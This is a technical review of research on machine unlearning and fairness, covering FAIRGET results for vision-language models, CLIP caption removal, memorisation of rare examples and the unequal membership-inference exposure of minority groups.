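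$$F_d(\mu) = \frac{2\,\Gamma(\frac{d}{2}+1)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma(\frac{d+1}{2})}\int_0^{\mu}(1-y^2)^{\frac{d-1}{2}}\,dy,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The constant $c$ measures how tightly people cluster. For each group and true label, no region of the ball may contain more than $c$ times its share of the volume. The smallest possible value is 1, when people are spread evenly.

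The table shows the largest possible increase in the equalized odds gap, in percentage points, for this most favourable case.

| Number of features | $\kappa = 0.0004$ | $\kappa = 0.01$ | $\kappa = 0.04$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 12.9 | 25.5 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 38.4 | 68.5 |
| 1,000 | 24.8 | 88.6 | 99.8 |

The guarantee is useful only when the parameters are extremely close or the model has very few features. With 1,000 features and $\kappa = 0.04$, it allows almost any change in the gap, which can't exceed 100 points anyway.

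Oesterling and colleagues also give a formula for $\kappa$. For a Newton step on ordinary logistic regression that deletes $m$ of $n$ records, it becomes

$$\kappa = \frac{m^2}{\lambda^3 (n-m)^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters. They set $\lambda$ to 0.0001 for Adult and COMPAS. Even if all 48,842 people in Adult were in the training data, deleting one of them would give a $\kappa$ of about 420, more than 10,000 times the largest value in the table. With 100 features, limiting the increase to two points would require about 200 million records at this setting. At the stronger penalty they used for HSLS, 0.01, it would require about 200,000. Deleting 100 records instead of one makes these requirements about 100 times larger.

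Clustering causes a further problem. Some features in the Adult dataset, such as occupation, take only a few values. If all the features were like this, the data would lie at separate points with no volume, and no finite $c$ would be large enough. In practice, if a bank approves scores above 0.500 and most qualified members of a group cluster at 0.501, a tiny change in the model's parameters could lead the bank to reject nearly all of them.

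In experiments, the Newton step did much better than this guarantee suggests. Its accuracy was within 0.1 points of retraining in every result that Oesterling and colleagues tabulate, and its equalized odds gap often matched retraining's exactly. PRU, a faster approximation of the same step, was less reliable. After 5% of COMPAS records were deleted at random, PRU's accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 65.2% for retraining. Although higher, this accuracy shows that PRU failed to reproduce retraining. Its fairness results also varied widely.

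#### Why the two theorems agree

Goel and colleagues measure the distance between networks layer by layer, and by that measure the two networks in the example differ by only 0.001. But these networks have no nonlinear steps, so multiplying their layers together reduces each to a single-layer model. The resulting weights are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1.331)$, which are 1.331 apart. Oesterling and colleagues' theorem uses the distance between these final weights, under which the two models are not close. The example also places everyone at four points, which violates the theorem's limit on clustering.

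Similar parameters in two linear models are some reassurance about fairness if few people are near the decision threshold. In deep networks, similar parameters don't guarantee similar fairness, so a developer has to compare the two models' errors for each group.

### A different meaning of "fairness"

Tran and Woo (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness in Machine Unlearning*, propose two conjectures about approximate methods, but their "fairness" concerns categories of images instead of groups of people. They look at a network's normalization layers, which rescale its internal features to a standard spread. At each of these layers $l$, they measure how much the features vary among images of each class $c$, such as horses or ships. The "fairness-gap" is the difference between the most and least variable classes:

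$$\epsilon^l = \max_c \sigma_c^l - \min_c \sigma_c^l.$$

Their first conjecture is that a robust unlearning method should preserve the original model's fairness-gap on the remaining classes. The second is that a larger gap makes a model more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to cause a mistake. They reason that high variance is a sign of overfitting and that an overfitted model reacts strongly to small changes.

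To test this, researchers removed every truck from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows the results for ResNet50, an image classifier.

| Method | Accuracy on remaining classes | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 92% | 52% |
| Further training on the retained set | 88% | 25% |
| Boundary Shrink (relabels trucks as similar classes) | 92% | 45% |
| Random labels | 78% | 22% |
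| SalUn | 82% | 12% |
| SCRUB | 88% | 19% |

Random labels, SalUn and SCRUB changed the fairness gap and did worst under attack, as the second conjecture predicts. Further training on the retained set was an exception. Its gap stayed close to the retrained model's, but its accuracy under attack was only 25%. On a vision transformer, the second type of network tested, accuracy under attack ranged only from 56% to 63%. Tran and Woo acknowledge that the relationship is imperfect, and they tested one dataset with one class removed.

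Even if both conjectures are true, the fairness-gap doesn't measure how a model's errors are distributed across classes. A network could represent all ships almost identically, giving them low variance, and still mistake most of them for aeroplanes. Tran and Woo don't report accuracy for each remaining class, so their results can't show whether a larger gap goes with more unequal errors.

An approximate method can cause damage that doesn't show up on ordinary test images. In one experiment, SCRUB's accuracy on normal images was only four percentage points lower than retraining's, but under attack it was 33 points lower. The experiment used CIFAR-10, which contains only images of animals and vehicles, so it can't show whether such damage would affect some groups of people more than others.

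## What happens in language and image-text models?

Removing records from one group can bias an image-text model even when its original training data was balanced. These models take a picture and a question and write an answer. Orsingher and colleagues trained two of them on facts about invented people, then repeated the training without half of one group's records. The demographic parity gap widened in seven of the eight tests. Each cell below gives the original model's gap, then the retrained model's, in percentage points.

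| Group that lost half its records | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Idefics3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing men | 4.25 to 30.42 | 7.08 to 22.00 |
| Adults with low net worth | 4.35 to 17.65 | 0.78 to 12.99 |
| Single Asian people | 4.64 to 6.36 | 9.08 to 8.18 |
| Tall women | 6.99 to 14.89 | 1.43 to 22.46 |

For right-wing men, the gap is the difference between how often the model describes men and women as right-wing. All of these changes result from the loss of data. Other tables in the same paper swap the results for right-wing men and adults with low net worth, so it isn't certain which loss had the larger effect, but the gap widens for both groups either way.

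### Four thousand invented people

The benchmark, FAIRGET, contains 4,000 fictional people, 40,000 pictures of them and about 225,000 questions with answers. Orsingher and colleagues invented the people because a model may already have been trained on the photographs in public face datasets. They generated more than 450,000 faces, used a classifier to label each one's age, sex and ethnicity, and chose 4,000 so that every combination of the three was equally common. They then used a second image generator to make ten pictures of each person.

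Each person also has ten written attributes, such as a name, home city, job, salary, height and political leaning. Some depend on the picture (names and birthplaces match the person's ethnicity, for example), but political leaning is random. No training question is about age, sex or ethnicity, but a model can still learn to connect these traits with the written attributes because the pictures show them.

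Half of the 4,000 people are used for training and deletion, and the other half for testing fairness. "Retraining" means repeating only this training stage, so the two models keep what they learned earlier from much larger collections of text and pictures.

The fairness test has to use people who were not in the model's training data, because memorisation can hide a bias. Suppose a model has memorised the politics of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, half of each right-wing. It will describe half of these men and half of these women as right-wing, even if it would label any other man left-wing. The bias appears when the model has to predict a stranger's politics from their face.

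No face in FAIRGET reveals a person's politics, so the model can't be good or bad at this task. The parity gap measures which stereotype the model uses instead. This matters if someone uses such a model to guess facts about strangers, but the gap is weak evidence of how accurate the model would be for each group on a task with a right answer.

### How balanced data becomes biased

If half of the 500 right-wing men in the same group of 1,000 men and 1,000 women ask for deletion, 250 of them remain alongside 500 left-wing men. Right-wing people then make up a third of the men but still half of the women. A model that guesses in proportion to its training data will have a parity gap of 16.7 percentage points.

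By the same arithmetic, deleting 10% of right-wing men produces a gap of 2.6 points, and deleting 90% produces a gap of 40.9.

The measured gaps for right-wing men, 30.4 and 22.0 points, are larger than 16.7, possibly because a model tends to give its most likely answer. If it always did so, a one-third share would lead it to describe no men as right-wing.

The retrained model's predictions match a real pattern in the remaining data, or exaggerate it. The deletion made the attribute rarer among those who stayed, as with De Min and colleagues' blond men. FAIRGET's results therefore apply when the people who withdraw share both a visible trait and the attribute that the model predicts. Orsingher and colleagues give the example of wealthy older people, whose withdrawal would lead a model to associate age with a lower net worth.

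Small differences in these results may be due to chance. When Orsingher and colleagues removed 10%, 50% and 90% of single Asian people's records, the retrained Qwen model's gap was 9.9, 6.4 and 29.6 points, although by the arithmetic it should have risen steadily. The original models had gaps of up to 9 points after training on nearly balanced data. The tables give one figure per test with no measure of variation between runs, so a change from 4.64 to 6.36 means very little, though one from 4.25 to 30.42 is much harder to explain as chance.

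### Are approximate methods fairer, or have they forgotten less?

The next table shows what happened when Orsingher and colleagues used nine approximate methods to remove half of the right-wing men from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. "Recall" is the percentage of questions about people in the forget set or the retained set that the model answers correctly.

| Model or method | How it works | Recall, forget set | Recall, retained set | Parity gap |
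|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 74.9 | 67.2 | 4.3 |
| Retrained | | 17.2 | 67.6 | 30.4 |
| Gradient ascent | Reverses training on the forget set | 63.1 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Gradient difference | Adds ordinary training on the retained set | 40.4 | 58.0 | 16.4 |
| "I don't know" | Teaches the model to decline questions about the forget set | 61.5 | 74.8 | 13.8 |
| Random labels | Trains on wrong answers | 39.8 | 59.0 | 2.5 |
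| FTTP | Uses gradient ascent only on words with personal details | 40.1 | 54.5 | 5.3 |
| SimNPO | Makes the deleted answers less likely, adjusting for their length | 42.8 | 61.8 | 6.6 |
| LUNAR | Redirects the model's internal activations | 19.8 | 16.7 | 5.9 |
| MIU | Weakens the link between image features and groups | 16.9 | 68.1 | 13.6 |
| FAUN | Imitates deleted people's activations with the group's main features removed | 34.8 | 57.6 | 0.2 |

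All nine approximate methods have a smaller gap than the retrained model. But the retrained model gets 17.2% of the deleted answers right by guessing, and most of the approximate methods get at least twice as many right. The pattern is similar for adults with low net worth and for Idefics3-8B. Compared with retraining, 34 of the 36 results across those four tests have a smaller gap, and 34 of the 36 recall more of the deleted answers.

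A method that does nothing would look fair on this benchmark, because the original model's gap is small. LUNAR did almost nothing when Orsingher and colleagues used it to remove data about adults with low net worth from Idefics3-8B. The resulting model had a gap of 0.02 points, the smallest in these tests, but it still recalled 68.3% of the answers it was meant to forget, compared with 69.1% for the original model.

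A method can also close the gap by making the model decline nearly every question, whatever the group. On Qwen, the "I don't know" method reduced the gap for adults with low net worth to 0.04 points. The model then recalled only 15.1% of the deleted answers, but also only 16.6% of the retained ones, down from about 67%.

Weak forgetting doesn't explain every small gap. In the table above, gradient difference and random labels recalled almost the same share of the deleted answers, about 40%, yet their gaps were 16.4 and 2.5 points. MIU, which De Min and colleagues designed for image classifiers, requires data on each person's group. It recalled about as much as the retrained model from both sets, and its gap was still less than half the retrained model's. However, MIU scored 41 on the membership inference test, where the retrained model scored 65 and chance is 50. This suggests that the deleted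 answers still looked more like training data than the retained ones did.

Another explanation is that approximate methods mostly change the model's answers about particular people, while a retrained model learns the proportions only from the people left in the data. The original model had learned from the deleted men that about half of men are right-wing. An approximate method may erase each man's record without changing that learned proportion. Users would benefit, but the removal would be incomplete, as it may have been with L1-sparse on FairFace.

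FAIRGET's overall score doesn't resolve this conflict. It averages a method's distance from a target on six measures, so lower is better. The retrained model sets the target for five of them, but the target for the parity gap is zero. On the test in the table, an exact copy of the retrained model would therefore score 5.1 points for its gap alone. FAUN scored 8.7.

The approximate methods also damaged the models' general abilities. Removing data about right-wing men lowered Qwen's score for reasoning about ordinary pictures on MME, a standard test, from 672 to 486 with FAUN and to 246 with gradient difference. Orsingher and colleagues explain that the retained set contained only FAIRGET's invented people, so it did nothing to preserve other skills.

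#### FAUN's advantage over SimNPO

Orsingher and colleagues, who developed FAUN, summarise its advantage over SimNPO as a parity gap of 6.35 points against 25.19. Both figures come from Idefics3-8B, but the FAUN figure is for adults with low net worth and the SimNPO figure is for right-wing men. The recall figures they quote with these gaps come from the other model, Qwen. The table compares the two methods on the same groups.

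| Model and group | FAUN's gap | SimNPO's gap | FAUN's recall of deleted answers | SimNPO's recall of deleted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, right-wing men | 0.18 | 6.61 | 34.8 | 42.8 |
| Qwen, adults with low net worth | 7.10 | 7.30 | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen, single Asian people | 5.38 | 4.54 | 41.4 | 43.6 |
| Qwen, tall women | 3.33 | 7.01 | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| Idefics, right-wing men | 1.02 | 25.19 | 29.8 | 34.0 |
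| Idefics, adults with low net worth | 6.35 | 4.90 | 32.0 | 33.7 |
| Idefics, single Asian people | 5.72 | 9.83 | 37.6 | 38.7 |
| Idefics, tall women | 10.57 | 0.29 | 28.4 | 31.9 |

For right-wing men, FAUN's gap on Idefics3-8B is 1.02 points and SimNPO's is 25.19, a larger advantage for FAUN than the headline suggests. For adults with low net worth, SimNPO has the smaller gap. FAUN has the smaller gap in five of the eight tests, and its average gap is 5.0 points against SimNPO's 8.2. Most of that difference comes from the test with right-wing men, without which the averages are 5.5 and 5.8.

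FAUN's advantage in forgetting is more consistent. It recalled fewer of the deleted answers than SimNPO in all eight tests, by 0.3 to 8 points.

FAUN also did better in the milder scenario, where right-wing men made up 75% of the people removed. Its gap on Qwen was 8.15 points, compared with 20.22 for SimNPO. Right-wing men are again the group for which SimNPO does badly, so this result adds little about other groups.

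### Making CLIP forget young women

The remaining evidence on models that handle pictures is about removing concepts, not training data. Haruna had CLIP match each of 19,962 celebrity photographs to the closest of four captions, which described a young woman, a young man, an old woman and an old man. Haruna deleted the "young woman" caption in one experiment, and in another blended it into the other three captions, adding more of it to those it most resembled.

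The table shows each group's accuracy with the smallest of the three CLIP models. The starting figures are derived from the averages, gaps and changes that Haruna reports.

| Group | Photographs | Original | Caption deleted | Caption blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 10,331 | 98.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Young men | 4,783 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 78.3 |
| Older women | 1,916 | 25.8 | 97.0 | 95.8 |
| Older men | 2,932 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 74.2 |

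The jump of 71 points is a large improvement for older women, although Haruna describes it as bias moving from one group to another. The original model mislabelled about three-quarters of them, and nearly all of those errors must have been "young woman", since deleting that caption corrected them. Deleting a caption doesn't change the ranking of the others, so photographs of other groups that already had the right label keep it. Young women do worse, because the model now always mislabels them, mostly as old women.

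Blending the captions lowered accuracy for young men, a group the unlearning did not target, by 14 points in this model and by 19 and 26 points in the other two.

Haruna explains the direction of the errors by measuring how similar CLIP's internal representations are. The average representation of young women's pictures has a similarity of 0.945 to that of older women's and 0.885 to that of young men's, so predictions move to a group of the same sex. The choice of captions would also produce this pattern, because "old woman" is the only remaining caption that mentions a woman.

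The study's "demographic parity gap" is really the difference between the highest and lowest group accuracy. It rose from 73 to 97 points when Haruna deleted the caption, but this includes young women, whose accuracy was zero by design. Among the other three groups, the difference fell from 67 to 52 points.

### Removing sexual content from image generators

Developers also use unlearning to stop image generators from producing sexual content. *Fairness Implications of Machine Unlearning* (Wei, Li and Marculescu, 2024) found that some of these methods increase a generator's existing biases, in the worst case to six times their original size.

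They trace the increase to the synthetic pictures that developers use as training data during unlearning. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 generated examples to teach a generator to respond to requests for nude pictures with pictures of clothed people. If 900 of the examples show men, the generator may also learn that a "person" is usually a man, which could change its pictures of doctors or teachers as well. The harm here comes from data that the developer added, so a better choice of pictures could reduce it.

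The removal itself can also be uneven. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that its own method and most of the others tested remove female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity. The paper attributes this to the generator, Stable Diffusion, which tends to produce women when the prompt is just "nudity". A method that targets whatever the word produces will therefore mostly target pictures of women.

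### Text-only models

No one seems to have deleted one group of people's records from a text-only language model and compared its fairness with a retrained model's. Kadhe and colleagues split the training data into shards but did not delete any of it. De Min and colleagues removed text examples, but their groups were kinds of sentence pairs, not people. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) concerns unequal privacy rather than bias in a model's answers.

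The closest evidence on the effects of losing data comes from attempts to make language models less toxic. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) tested several approaches, including training a model on text that had passed a toxicity filter. Detoxified models lost more of their ability to handle African-American English than English associated with white speakers. The toxicity classifier was also more likely to label tweets in African-American English as toxic, so a filter based on it would tend to remove more of that dialect. This would affect the training data much as if deletion requests had come disproportionately from speakers of that dialect.

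*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found the same pattern in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Detoxification raised perplexity most for African-American English and for text with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The models in both studies are old, and most of the methods changed a model's behaviour without removing training data.

Research on correcting facts is also relevant, because a deletion request usually concerns facts about a particular person. *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (2024) tested 3,516 direct edits to model parameters that changed biographical details, such as someone's citizenship or field of work. Afterwards, the models were less accurate, particularly about Asian, African and Middle Eastern people. Changing someone's gender or citizenship also led to more sexism and xenophobia in generated text. Replacing a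 fact is different from erasing it, but both can disturb what a model has learned about similar people.

#### Unlearning stereotypes

Most work on bias and unlearning in text-only models uses unlearning to remove stereotypes on purpose, and this can overcorrect. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) compares how likely a model is to complete a sentence with a gender stereotype or with its opposite. The original model gave the stereotype a probability of 0.709. After a standard unlearning method, the probability was 0.008, so the model almost always completed the sentence with the opposite. The gap between the two options grew from 0.418 to 0.984. Training the model directly to equalise the two probabilities gave a gap of 0.064. The standard method overcorrects because it pushes the model away from the stereotype without setting an even balance as the target.

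Removing one stereotype can also change others, but studies disagree about whether it weakens or strengthens them. *Towards Transfer Unlearning* (2024) found that reducing gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model, also reduced bias about race and religion. But gender bias itself fell only slightly, from 58.4% to 56.1% on one test where 50% means no preference for stereotypes. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four ways of reducing bias on ten models and found that reducing one kind frequently made other kinds worse or made the text less coherent. The second study covers many more models, so a developer shouldn't count on reducing one bias to reduce others.

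The effects also vary between languages. In *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), unlearning stereotypes in one language often reduced them in others, but by widely varying amounts. Neutral answers in Japanese increased greatly in nearly every experiment, whichever language the researchers had targeted. But perplexity on Japanese text also rose substantially, so some of those answers may reflect a loss of ability in Japanese. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that unlearning in one language can even reinforce harmful content in others. It also notes that most experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Both models that Orsingher and colleagues tested are below that size.

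## Is the data of minorities harder to remove?

Examples with rare features are often harder to remove, because models memorise them more. In one set of experiments, approximate unlearning usually left clearer traces of emails with rare phone area codes than of ordinary emails. But area codes are not demographic groups, and no published study seems to have compared how completely unlearning removes the data of people of different races, sexes or ages. The nearest evidence, from models that have had no deletions, suggests that people from small groups are more exposed on average, with clear exceptions.

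The deletion itself may be unfair if two people make the same request and one person's data remains easier to detect in the model than the other's.

### Why models memorise rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) traces memorisation to the "long tail" of most datasets, which contain a few common types of example and many rare ones. Suppose a bank's records include just one fisherman who earns money only in summer, and he repaid his loan. Nothing in the other records shows how such borrowers behave. The model can either fit his record, and so rate people like him as good risks, or ignore it.

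Fitting the record helps if more fishermen apply later. It is useless if he is a one-off, or if a clerk entered the wrong outcome. A single record can't show which of these is true, so a training procedure that ignores all such records will also miss the useful ones. Feldman proves that this has a cost:

$$\text{error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau \times (\text{expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong}).$$

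The factor $\tau$ is large when many types are just common enough to appear about once in the data. In Feldman's numerical example, 50,000 examples come from 50,000 types, with the second most common type half as frequent as the first, the third one-third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are each the only one of their type, and a model that doesn't fit them has an error rate about seven percentage points higher than necessary.

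Feldman defines memorisation by comparing models trained with and without an example $i$:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{right about } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{right about } i \mid \text{trained without } i].$$

The probabilities are calculated over repeated training runs. If 95% of models trained with the fisherman's record predict his outcome correctly, but only 25% of those trained without it do, his score is 0.70. An office worker who resembles thousands of other customers might score 0.01.

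Measuring memorisation directly would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 2,000 models on random 70% portions of ImageNet and compared the models that had seen each image with those that had not. About 32% of the images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. The highly memorised images were unusual examples, outliers and mislabelled pictures, as the theory predicts. Memorisation was much rarer for handwritten digits, which vary less. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), reports further support from text data, but cautions that theoretical results on the need for memorisation may not apply to more typical datasets.

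### What this means for deletion

The memorisation score also measures how much an unlearning method has to undo. On the office worker's record, the original model already performs almost exactly as a retrained model would, so even a method that did nothing would pass a test on it. For the fisherman, the chance of a correct answer has to fall from 95% to 25%. A method that makes the same modest adjustment for both men will leave much more of the fisherman's record in the model.

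Removing rare examples also lowers accuracy on similar people. When Feldman and Zhang removed the most memorised 32% of ImageNet, accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for a random 32%. The difference is small, probably in part because the memorised images include mislabelled ones that don't improve accuracy.

The effect is clearer for individual images. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs included 1,462 different test images, about 3% of the test set, and 1,298 of these test images depended this strongly on only one training image. The two images in a pair usually looked alike.

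So if the bank fully removes the fisherman's record, the next fisherman who applies may get a worse decision. Removing it only partly may prevent that, but then the first man doesn't get the deletion he asked for.

These scores measure the effect of removing one record at a time, which can understate the effect of removing a whole group. If the bank has records on two very similar fishermen, either record can substitute for the other, so both may have low scores. The model loses its information about fishermen only when both records are removed.

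### Emails with rare area codes

*Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* tests whether rare data leave more traces after unlearning. Its main dataset contains about 536,000 emails from 158 employees of Enron, a former energy company. The Houston area code, 713, appears 135,307 times, while 484, the code for Allentown, Pennsylvania, appears once. Most tests of unlearning choose the forget set at random, so it would almost never include an email with a code like 484.

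The researchers compared three forget sets, each with 100 emails that contain phone numbers:

1. The random set is an ordinary random choice.
2. The canary set has the same 100 emails, but with the area code changed to 484. (A canary is an example that researchers plant in the data to see whether a model reveals it.)
3. The minority set has 100 real emails with the rarest area codes.

For each forget set, GPT-2 was trained further on 10,000 emails that included the set. An unlearning method was then applied, and the result was compared with a model retrained without the forget set. The canary emails differ from the random ones only in the area code, so any extra leakage must come from that difference.

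However, the canary set tests something closer to removing a whole group at once than removing one unusual person, so it is not quite a test of rarity. Putting 484 in 100 of 10,000 emails makes it fairly common in the training data, though almost absent from the emails that remain after the removal.

#### How PrivLeak works

A membership inference test scores each email by how likely it is to have been in the training data. One version simply checks how well the model predicts the email's text. The test's AUC is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random email from the forget set than to a random email the model never saw, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. PrivLeak compares the AUC for the unlearned and retrained models:

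$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

A retrained model scores zero by definition, so any leakage PrivLeak measures is an effect of the removal method. A positive score means traces of the deleted emails remain. A negative score means the model predicts the emails worse than if it had never seen them, which can also reveal that someone asked for their removal.

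For one method on GPT-2, the calculation is

$$\text{random: } \frac{0.472 - 0.432}{0.432} = 0.093, \qquad \text{minority: } \frac{0.361 - 0.312}{0.312} = 0.157.$$

The minority PrivLeak score is 69% higher, but the differences in AUC, 0.040 and 0.049, are much closer together. More than half of the increase comes from dividing by the retrained model's AUC, which is lower for emails with rare codes because the model predicts them less accurately. At least in this case, the percentage overstates how much more detectable the rare emails are.

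All four AUCs are also below 0.5, so an outsider who relied on this test alone would do worse than guessing. PrivLeak shows that an unlearned model differs from a retrained one, but not that someone could pick out the deleted emails.

#### More leakage, much of it from before the deletion

The researchers tested six unlearning methods and three membership inference tests on two language models, GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B. They repeated the experiment with rare email domains and with rare years of judgment in cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In most combinations, leakage was at least 20% higher for the canary or minority set than for the random set.

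The table gives PrivLeak scores for GPT-2 and area codes, using the test based on how well the model predicts the text. The last two columns show how much each method reduced the score from its level before unlearning.

| Method | Random | Canary | Minority | Reduction, random | Reduction, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 | | |
| Random labels | 0.118 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 38% | 38% |
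| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 | 53% | 63% |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 | 12% | 6% |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 86% | 64% |
| Last layers trained further | 0.190 | 0.278 | 0.337 | 0% | 1% |

Before any unlearning, the score for the minority emails was 79% higher than for the random ones. Unlearning with random labels reduced both scores by the same proportion, and gradient ascent reduced the minority score by more. Much of the inequality in these results comes from the original training, and most of the unlearning methods fail to correct it.

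The results for email domains are less reassuring. The random-label method reduced leakage by 89% for random emails but by only 61% for emails with rare domains. Gradient ascent went too far on the random emails, with a score of −0.279, but left a score of 0.739 on those with rare domains.

Some exceptions also go in the other direction. On Llama-2 with area codes, gradient ascent went too far on both sets, and further on the random emails (−0.562) than on the minority ones (−0.464). Each result comes from one random seed, so small differences mean little.

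Training the last layers further had almost no effect, perhaps because little of the memorisation is there. When Feldman and Zhang tried to detect memorised images by training only a network's last layer, they failed completely, and concluded that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers. But retraining the last layers from scratch worked much better on GPT-2, so this can't be the whole explanation.

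Averages over 100 emails can also hide differences between individuals. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) adapts the membership inference test to each example and finds that the usual tests overestimate how much privacy unlearning provides. Several methods made some deleted examples harder to detect but others easier. Unlearning could even expose people who had not asked for deletion, by making the remaining training examples easier to detect. Methods unlearn different examples at different speeds, and simple attempts to choose a separate stopping point for each one did not solve the problem. Standard tests can overstate forgetting in other ways too, as Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) found in a Microsoft Research study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

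#### Adding noise

Langevin unlearning, the method in the worked example, had the best balance of privacy and usefulness in the email experiments. It limits how far any one example can move the parameters at each step and adds random noise, during both the original training and further training on the retained set. With GPT-2 and area codes, it scored 0.093 for the random set, 0.144 for the canary set and 0.157 for the minority set, about half the scores of an ordinary model before unlearning.

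Nearly all of this benefit came from the noise in the original training. A model trained with noise scored 0.097, 0.152 and 0.170 before any unlearning. So a company that trained its model without noise can't expect the same result from adding noise after a removal request arrives. The gap between random and rare emails remained.

Noise works by limiting memorisation, so under Feldman's theory it should reduce accuracy more for rare groups than for common ones. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) found such a pattern when they trained models on datasets common in fairness research with differential privacy, a formal guarantee that usually relies on added noise. Accuracy stayed acceptable for some subgroups but fell almost to chance for others, often under-represented ones. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) reports that setting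 the limit on each example's effect separately for each group can narrow the differences in exposure without making the model less useful overall.

### From area codes to people

The email study uses "minority" for any under-represented value, demographic or not. Feldman's rare types don't have to match human categories either, and often reflect low-level features of how a model represents its data. A bank customer from a small ethnic group may have finances like those of thousands of others, and one from the majority may be the bank's only fisherman.

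De Min and colleagues' results for young Black adults suggest that removal was incomplete, but they don't show how well the same methods would have removed another group's photographs. The best available substitute is to compare how easily each group's records can be detected before any deletion. If an unlearning method then makes everyone's records less detectable by a similar proportion, the people whose records were easiest to detect will remain the most exposed.

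Evidence of unequal exposure goes back to at least 2019, when *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* reported that minority groups in a set of face photographs were more vulnerable to membership inference. The most important study of real patients is *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026). It found that membership inference was disproportionately successful against under-represented groups, whether defined by disease, self-reported race, insurance, sex or the way the image was taken. Many more patients were highly exposed in larger models. Membership inference was almost perfect for some patients, so an average over all patients badly understated their risk.

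Suleymanov and colleagues also found the highest risk in the smallest subgroups. They defined subgroups by both demographic group and true label, so a subgroup can be small because its members have an unusual outcome for their demographic group.

A group's size alone doesn't determine how exposed its members' records are, as *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) shows for the Adult income data. Some explanations identify the training records behind a prediction, and the paper measures how likely these explanations are to reveal a person's record. The table shows the results when each explanation identifies one record.

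| Group | Share of the data | Likelihood of being revealed |
|---|---|---|
| White | 86% | 10% |
| Black | 10% | 9% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 3% | 21% |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 1% | 8% |
| Other | 0.8% | 16% |
| Aged 10 to 20 | 5% | 0% |

Asian people and Pacific Islanders were twice as exposed as white people, but Black people were slightly less exposed. Only 12% of the Black people in the data earned over $50,000, compared with 25% of everyone, so a model could usually predict their label without memorising them. Black high earners may still be more exposed than the average for Black people suggests, because their labels are harder to predict. Labels were even easier to predict for people under 20, since only three of the 2,510 were high earners.

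Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used chest X-rays to test a related idea, that a patient's presence in the training data is easier to detect when a model's internal representation clearly reveals their sex, race or age. For each set-up, they trained 200 small classifiers on top of an existing image model, each on a random half of the patients. They measured a patient's exposure by how well one could tell from the classifiers' outputs which of them had trained on that patient. On CheXpert, one of their two datasets, all 72 correlations between exposure and how clearly the model represented a patient's demographics were close to zero. Erasing most of the demographic information that a linear model could read left exposure almost unchanged.

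The patients most exposed were those with unusual findings or few similar patients in the data. This fits Feldman's theory better than an explanation based on demographics. But it doesn't contradict Knolle and colleagues, because Askari and Golnari adjusted for group size and did not compare exposure between groups. If one group has more patients with unusual findings, that group will still be more exposed on average.

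How long a model trains can matter even more. With one image model, the share of patients whose membership in the training data was almost certain rose from 2.9% to 59.3% when the classifier trained for 30 passes through the data instead of five. Diagnostic performance did not improve. A hospital that stops training earlier may therefore have much less to remove when a patient asks for deletion.

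Incomplete removal could also affect a patient's own care. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) finds that training on a patient's past records changes the model's predictions about that patient's future records, even when their health has changed. The predictions may depend on who the patient is rather than on the disease. If a patient with a rare condition withdraws an old scan, it could still influence their diagnosis years later.

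## Can data be removed while accuracy stays even across groups?

Data can often be removed while accuracy stays even across groups. When De Min and colleagues retrained their models with extra weight on the remaining members of the group that had lost data, accuracy for that group came within two points of the original model's on three of four datasets. Such methods work less well when few members remain, and most require knowing each person's group. They also produce a model that differs by design from an ordinary retrained one, which can make it harder to check that the deleted data are gone.

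### Giving the remaining members more weight

Reweighting makes training draw the remaining members of a depleted group more often. Each group $g$ gets a weight equal to its old size divided by its new one, and training draws example $i$ in proportion to its group's weight:

$$\alpha_g = \frac{n_g^{\text{before}}}{n_g^{\text{after}}}, \qquad P(i) = \frac{\alpha_{g_i}}{\sum_j \alpha_{g_j}}.$$

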